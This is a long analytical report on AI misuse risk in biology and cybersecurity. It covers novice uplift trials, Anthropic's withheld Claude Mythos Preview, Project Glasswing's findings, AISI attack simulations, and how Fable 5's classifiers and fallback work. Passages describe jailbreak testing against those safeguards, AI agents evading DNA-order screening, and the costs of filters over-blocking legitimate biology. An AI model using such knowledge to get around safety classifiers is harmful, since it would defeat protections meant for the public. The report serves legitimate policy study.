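The invented filter described earlier prevents $1.8 billion of harm a year if the model is dangerous, and costs honest users $0.45 billion a year whether or not it is. A developer who doesn't know whether the model is dangerous should use the filter once the chance of danger exceeds 0.45 ÷ 1.8, or 25%. An equally effective but narrower filter that costs $0.05 billion is worthwhile from about 3%. Withdrawing the model would cost honest users $5 billion a year, which is too much even if the danger is certain.

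On this reasoning, the 2025 decisions look sensible. Both companies released their models, and Anthropic aimed its new measures narrowly at weapons development. A fairly small chance of catastrophe could justify such narrow measures. It would have been a much weaker reason to withhold the models from the public, or to use filters that blocked a large share of ordinary biology, as later filters did.

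There is a reasonable case for waiting instead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that stay on a company's servers, since small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument works for fraud, where attempts are common and most are small, but it is weaker in biology, where the first misuse anyone notices might be an outbreak. Waiting also risks irreversible harm from an epidemic, whereas a company can relax a filter when better evidence arrives.

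A standard based on what companies cannot rule out may end up covering every model. A trial with ten people per group is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and a company that ran no trials could truthfully say that it had ruled nothing out. As models improve, developers also run out of tests on which a model scores low enough to reassure them. In 2026, OpenAI extended the reasoning to cybersecurity when it said that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber skill in one of its models. Companies applying this precautionary standard need better experiments to distinguish dangerous models from untested ones.

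### Expert questions and novices at computers

The easiest way to measure a model's knowledge of biology is to give it an exam. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, built the Virology Capabilities Test from difficult practical problems like those in a virologist's work. The test became well known because the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities, a result cited in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

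Each question has between four and ten statements, and a person or model scores only by identifying every correct one. Random guessing on a question with four statements succeeds one time in sixteen. Experts with internet access but no language models, given 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored only about 22%.

The examination tests a model by itself. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested how novices perform when they use one. On eight sets of biology tasks, they compared novices who had several leading models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, higher than the experts, while novices without them scored 5.1%. The comparison with experts may favour the novices somewhat, because the study generally gave them ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

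The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did most of the written tests over two months, alternating between having models and not having them. Another 47 people with programming experience each typically did one longer task. An effect this large is unlikely to be chance, but ten people are weak evidence of how novices in general would do, even though they gave many answers.

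On one of the eight task sets, the models made no clear difference. Novices with only the internet scored 58% on a long virology problem, and those with models scored 53%. Everyone had received the key published paper on the subject, so nobody needed a model to find it. The researchers suspect this removed the models' advantage, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right, much of a model's benefit on such a task comes from finding the right source, and its marginal uplift depends on how hard that source is to find without it.

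The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. So a model's own score can be a poor guide to how well its users will do. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the safeguards hardly worked. But only 11% used Opus 4, so the figure is weak evidence about the protections Anthropic introduced with that model.

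### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these people did any laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of novices doing such work between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

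Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that represented the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using language models. They had to find out for themselves what each task required, and they could try again as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

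The researchers' preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the true ratio between the groups could plausibly lie anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6. Before the trial, the team had expected success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for the study had predicted 27% and 12%, so almost everyone had underestimated how hard the work would be. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

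The other measures hint at a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and the people with models finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the team devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a likely range from 0.74 to 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which is about as much as the data can support.

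The trial tested the fear behind the Opus 4 decision almost directly, since the available models included Opus 4 with its classifiers off. In hindsight, the fear looks somewhat exaggerated. But the trial did not rule out a doubling of an attacker's chances, and its results came out nine months after the release, too late to inform Anthropic's decision.

Speed is a recurring problem with such trials. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A large written test costs a similar amount, but the time is harder to find when developers release new models every few months.

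### Why good answers did not become finished experiments

The obvious explanation is that novices lack hands-on skill, which reading about a technique does not teach. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the questions in tests such as the virology examination, and use expert vocabulary. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Many participants with access to the models did not use them fully, and 40% uploaded no images for a model to examine. Yet the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the others, so more use alone would not have closed the gap.

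A small improvement in a model's exam score can also make a large difference in the laboratory, provided that the person using it has the manual skill to carry out its advice. This is because a wrong decision in an experiment, unlike a wrong exam answer, can ruin everything after it. If a task requires five correct decisions and a model advises correctly on each 80% of the time, someone who follows all its advice has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of getting all five right. If the model improves to 95%, the chance rises to 77%.

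There is now some evidence that bad advice caused many of the participants' failures. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose suitable materials and a suitable method, which they did at the computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the participants with models used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 as having asked for the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made the failures look like a lack of laboratory skill.

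The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. The reanalysis still undermines the reassuring interpretation of the trial, that chatbots cannot teach laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect a repeat of the trial to find a larger effect, but nobody has yet published one of similar size with 2026 models.

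### Skill, materials and baselines

Sceptics have long argued that biological weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term groups together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse mainly require the basic skills.

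The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which many specialists had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only about one in seventeen participants completed the three core tasks during eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory. Novices can learn basic skills, but combining several of them is still hard. Brent and McKelvey (2025) also argue, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows what a determined amateur can learn, but making explosives does not involve keeping organisms alive, as biological work often does.

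The difficulty of getting materials is a stronger objection, because the trials mostly didn't test it. Active Site supplied the laboratory and everything in it, and the people in Anthropic's planning trial never had to buy anything. A real attacker would have to obtain equipment and supplies without attracting attention. This barrier may also weaken. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents beat the typical expert on a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In June 2026, scientists and AI company staff signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on synthetic DNA. Those controls would help against attackers using any AI model or none.

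The choice of baseline can also change the answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. The trial compared novices who used Beam with novices who used a rival model, Kimi K3, so it tested what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available. It could not show how much either model adds beyond the internet. Reflection reports that the results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The design is a defensible way to measure the marginal risk of one release, but small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

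Even a solid figure for uplift in the laboratory would not translate directly into danger. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold effect in a future repeat of the Active Site trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited but expects that specialised biology models could change this, according to a report on a New York Times analysis by the Greek news site Enikos (2026).

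Perhaps the most serious weakness of the trials is that they study novices. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI models than beginners do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. There are fewer such people, but they start with a better chance of success. A trial that finds little benefit for beginners gives limited reassurance about people with this training.

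### The judgments of 2026

Anthropic's position has hardened since the Opus 4 decision. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests published on 9 June 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July, according to that model's system card. By September, Anthropic judged outright that Claude Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Anthropic considered the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

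It is now less clear whether Anthropic's newest models cross the higher threshold, CB-2. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later concluded, with "some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 too. Similar doubt about the lower threshold had led Anthropic to adopt stricter protections in 2025, but doubt about the higher one did not do so in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

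Anthropic had also revised its definition of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card, to follow "the threat model of concern" more closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the new wording considers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help someone develop a new weapon. For example, a model that made a team of ordinary scientists much faster might never meet the definition. The new wording may still be an improvement, since it is more specific about who the attackers are and what they lack, but changing a threshold as the company's models approach it is likely to raise suspicion.

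The protections have also been difficult to apply. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025, when it first deployed them, to April 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that the biological misuse it had disrupted since December 2025 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not its stronger Fable or Mythos models.

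MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, wants Anthropic to develop new tests for CB-2 with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent assessments of the risk. Anthropic's policy does not require independent assessments for biology alone. It requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review.

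## Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The company withheld the model because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, even though it also surpassed its predecessors at programming and reasoning in general. In 2025, when Anthropic was worried about the biological risks of a new model, it added safeguards and released it.

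Anthropic offered the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair the most important systems before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Participants could use the model to search for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

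Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary. It intended to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, but in May it said that no company yet had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with stricter filters, and in October it began moving Glasswing's members into a wider access programme for security professionals.

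Seven years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's forecast of how people would use convincing text was hard to test before release. Anthropic's claim was easier to test because a software flaw can be demonstrated. The models also differ greatly in ability. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus estimates that GPT-2 could handle cyber tasks that take a human expert 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model when it announced Mythos Preview, could handle tasks that take about three hours.

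### Why repair and attack begin with the same work

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account, attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, meaning the ability to work through a long task without help. The launch announcement also credited coding and reasoning, but not autonomy. Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees the same pattern across the industry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

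A security flaw is a place where a program does something its author did not intend. Programmers routinely look for such places by reading code, guessing where it might go wrong, running it to check, and trying again. Mythos Preview worked the same way in Anthropic's tests. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, gave the model a short prompt asking it to look for a security flaw, and let it experiment. The model then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration that the flaw was real.

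A defender needs that demonstration because maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, have little time for false alarms. An attacker needs it as a first step towards a working exploit. Their work differs only after that, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker works out how to use the flaw.

The overlap is not complete, though. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and in internal tests that model almost never developed an exploit on its own. So for a short time, Anthropic was selling the public a model that favoured defenders. Mythos Preview was good at both defence and attack. Carlini and colleagues still advised defenders without access to it to search their code with public models, which were finding serious flaws almost everywhere the researchers looked. If they are right, withholding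 Mythos Preview harmed ordinary defenders less than its test results suggest. Those defenders missed some of the worst and best-hidden flaws, but public models could already find more flaws than most of them could repair.

Patches can also help attackers. Anyone who compares the old code with the patched code can see where the flaw was, and users who have not installed the patch remain exposed. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits from public records of known flaws without human help, a job that had taken skilled researchers days or weeks. Defenders therefore have less time to get a patch installed after they publish it.

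### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 by testing whether each could turn a set of flaws in the web browser Firefox into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had repaired them before the test. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29.

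This test measured only exploitation, because the models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. The 181 successes came from repeated attempts on one set of flaws, so they are not 181 different ways to attack Firefox. Users who had installed Mozilla's fixes were safe from all of these attacks. The test shows that the earlier gap between finding flaws and exploiting them had mostly closed within one generation of models.

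Another test combined the two skills. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst failure each run caused, from a basic crash (level 1) to complete control over what the program does next (level 5). Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Ten successes in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker who can afford that many runs can ignore the failures.

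The researchers also searched for unreported flaws, since a model cannot have memorised those from its training data. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Finding such old flaws is impressive evidence of skill, but a flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger, and Carlini and colleagues thought the one in FFmpeg would be hard to exploit.

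Cost is more relevant to marginal uplift. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. One complex exploit for Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, took under a day and cost under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. They presumably knew how to program, so their success is weaker evidence of what a complete beginner could do.

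### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI tested Mythos Preview independently, partly with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real intrusion may require dozens of successful steps across many computers. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

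Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the model. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the increase from three to six could be luck. The newer version also solved a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which is a clearer sign of progress because the April version had failed to finish it.

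Neither network had staff watching for intruders, and both lacked defensive software that real companies often use. The model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it had network access, but that the tests could not establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

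Later models have gone beyond Mythos Preview's April results by succeeding on a harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on this network.

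In the December test, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody responding to alerts. A setup mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly finds.

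### How fast the skill is growing

AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision makes a large difference over a year:

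- doubling every 8 months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8;
- doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model tested a few weeks later, exceeded both trends, but the test had too few hard tasks to show clearly by how much. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Many of the task lengths are also experts' estimates, because AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes results comparable over the years but understates what a model can do with a higher limit.

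Lyptus used different tasks and ten professional security experts, and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The estimates are close enough to support planning in months rather than years, but attacks and the damage from them may not double at the same rate.

### The dispute over the announcement

Anthropic's lead was short. On 30 April, a little over three weeks after the announcement, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs (AISI later reported 3) and beat Mythos Preview on a range of single-task challenges. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. In June, Anthropic was still predicting that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, though one competitor already had one.

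The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the public could already use OpenAI's model. He also cited an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he considered just as good if the user supplies more "scaffolding", the instructions and software that guide a model through a task.

If an expert must provide that scaffolding by telling the small model where to look and then checking its answers, the model offers a novice much less than Mythos Preview, which needed only a short prompt and a simple setup. But a criminal group with one such expert could build the scaffolding once and reuse it. The small-model argument is therefore stronger for skilled attackers, who could already do the most damage, than for beginners.

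Other sceptics suspected a sales pitch. Patrick Garrity, who tracks software flaws at the security company VulnCheck, was surprised by how little evidence came with the claim of thousands of serious flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he recalls wondering whether the project was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". Anthropic had something to gain, because a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its maker, and Glasswing's members were to pay for the model once their free credits ran out.

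In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. The company had a good reason for secrecy, because in April more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. As a partial remedy, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the written details, for each undisclosed finding. When Anthropic later releases those details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. This prevents the company from inventing findings afterwards, but it doesn't let outsiders judge in the meantime whether the flaws are serious.

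Anthropic's supporters could point to attacks that required many steps. Mythos Preview had linked four flaws into a single browser exploit, and no model before it had completed AISI's 32-step attack, so similar scores on isolated tasks could hide a real difference. They could also cite the partners' results. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

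The skill was real, whatever Anthropic's motives for publicising it. Partners with free access to an unreleased model may be inclined to praise it, but Mozilla had to change its own product to make those repairs, and AISI ran its own tests. The sceptics have a better case that the skill did not stay unusual for long, which matters more for a policy of withholding.

### What Glasswing found and how much was repaired

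By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic did not report how many of these had been fixed. It has published fuller figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. Coopersmith (2026) shared the company's first public count with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November.

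| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that maintainers had patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched reports tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual backlog may be somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the reports are mistaken.

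The number of mistaken findings is disputed. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94% as real. That figure includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. It also gives little indication of severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for only 62%. Also, 63% of the reports sent by November had gone to maintainers without outside review.

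The results were particularly poor for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and analysed 34 of them. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, while the rest were still undecided. One project cannot overturn the 94% figure, but this example illustrates how much work checking the reports can create for a maintainer.

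Garrity counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the company's headline total for the same date was 629. That total includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's reports, but the size of the gap makes Schneier's suspicion of the data easier to understand. Garrity also traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them.

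He takes the last number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally be a sign that private reporting worked, since its purpose is to get flaws repaired before anyone exploits them. The number also excludes the thousands of findings still awaiting disclosure. Exploitation of published flaws is therefore a weak test of either view. A better test would be how often attackers independently find the flaws Anthropic has not yet disclosed, but nobody has published that figure.

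### Who gains, attackers or defenders

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. When fuzzers became widespread, people worried that they would help attackers, and to some extent they did. Fuzzers later became a standard defensive tool, and the researchers expect developers to use models similarly, to catch bugs before shipping new code. But they acknowledge that attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies release such models carelessly.

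The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but imperfect. When a fuzzer crashes a program, an expert must still work out whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview can often make that judgment too, so attackers have less need for the scarce expertise that used to limit them. Attackers also have an easier task than defenders, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders must fix every important flaw and get the patches installed.

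Defenders' main problem is now how fast flaws get fixed, which depends greatly on who owns the software. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool based on a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. The British government has used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in its systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to write patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

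The same model can help a large company and temporarily leave a volunteer project worse off, with a long list of flaws that others may find before it can repair them. This supports the decision to start with a limited group, since a wider release would have increased the number of people searching for flaws much faster than the number able to fix them. It also suggests that money for maintainers was at least as important as access to the model. Anthropic's $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million in credits for finding more flaws.

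The argument for restriction also depends on what attackers need. British ministers wrote to businesses in April, stressing that most successful attacks still exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords, which attackers can use without a model that finds 27-year-old flaws. But AI can also make these simple attacks cheaper and more numerous. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed an expected rise in attacks to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a vast scale, rather than to new methods invented by AI. If Horne is right, basic security work would prevent much of the added harm, whichever models attackers can get.

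A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something AI does not, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders. It also casts doubt on whether withholding one model can contain the technology, since OpenAI and the Chinese security company 360 were already developing similar tools.

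### The first official reactions

Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials by the time it announced Glasswing. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve quickly met with banks about the risk, and regulators elsewhere worried about the effect on the global banking system.

British ministers sent their letter to businesses on 15 April, eight days after the announcement. It described Mythos as "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier models and warned that attackers would target companies of every size, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. The ministers told company boards to take direct responsibility for cyber risk and obtain a basic security certificate. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, similarly warned in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that attackers would benefit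 from the same searches that help developers.

Other governments asked for access to the model, which put Anthropic in an unusual position for a private company. It had decided by itself that the model was too dangerous for general release, and its announcement included no fixed skill level against which outsiders could check that decision. It also chose the first partners, and so decided which organisations, and in effect which countries' infrastructure, would get early protection. The June expansion widened the group, but each new member still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The US government later set its own cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 but kept it classified.

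## Claude Fable 5 and the cost of blocking dual-use requests

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, uses classifiers that send risky requests to a weaker model. Members of Project Glasswing received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards lifted.

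The new model was at least as skilled as Mythos Preview, so the case for releasing it depended on better safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards.

Withholding a general-purpose model because of its cyber skill also denies it to accountants, lawyers and most programmers, who don't need that skill. Splitting the model into Fable and Mythos gave them access to it. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the safeguards, and in those sessions Fable performed as well as Mythos. The safeguards hinder people in the remaining sessions, including biologists and security workers with harmless aims.

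### From request to fallback

When a classifier stops Fable from answering, a weaker model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the process in its apps:

1. The classifiers check the user's request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, search results and attached files. A block can therefore result from text the user never typed.
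2. If they detect a restricted subject, they stop Fable, either before it answers or partway through.
3. The system runs the request again on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch, and labels the answer with that model's name.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Fable may then fall back again, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

Developers who build their own products on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise the request simply ends in a refusal.

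At launch, the announced restrictions covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil Claude into competing models. Requests in all of these categories went to Claude Opus 4.8. Biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable in those fields.

A fallback to Opus is much better than a refusal for a student who wants to understand cell division, because Opus can explain that well. It is less useful to a scientist who chose Fable because Opus had already failed. The scientist may also pay twice, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer begins and charges separately for the Opus answer. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at the same point. Anthropic charges for the blocked biology requests to discourage coordinated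 attacks on the safeguards, and says that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives.

The filters did well in testing before launch. They kept Fable from making any progress on a set of cyber tasks, although the testers did not try to evade them. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect an attacker before the attack grows.

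### The safety margin

Some cyber requests are plainly harmful, such as one for a chain of software exploits, while others are ambiguous, such as a search for security flaws. Fable's classifiers were designed to block both kinds. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so Fable answers only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

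The margin compensates for the classifier's errors. For example, a classifier might score each request from 0 to 100 for danger. Harmful requests usually score above 70, but a cleverly worded one may score only 50. A cutoff at 70 would let that request through. Lowering the cutoff to 40 would block it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

It also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many of them unlock only one narrow behaviour, so a user who gets slightly past the cutoff may get just a harmless answer that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

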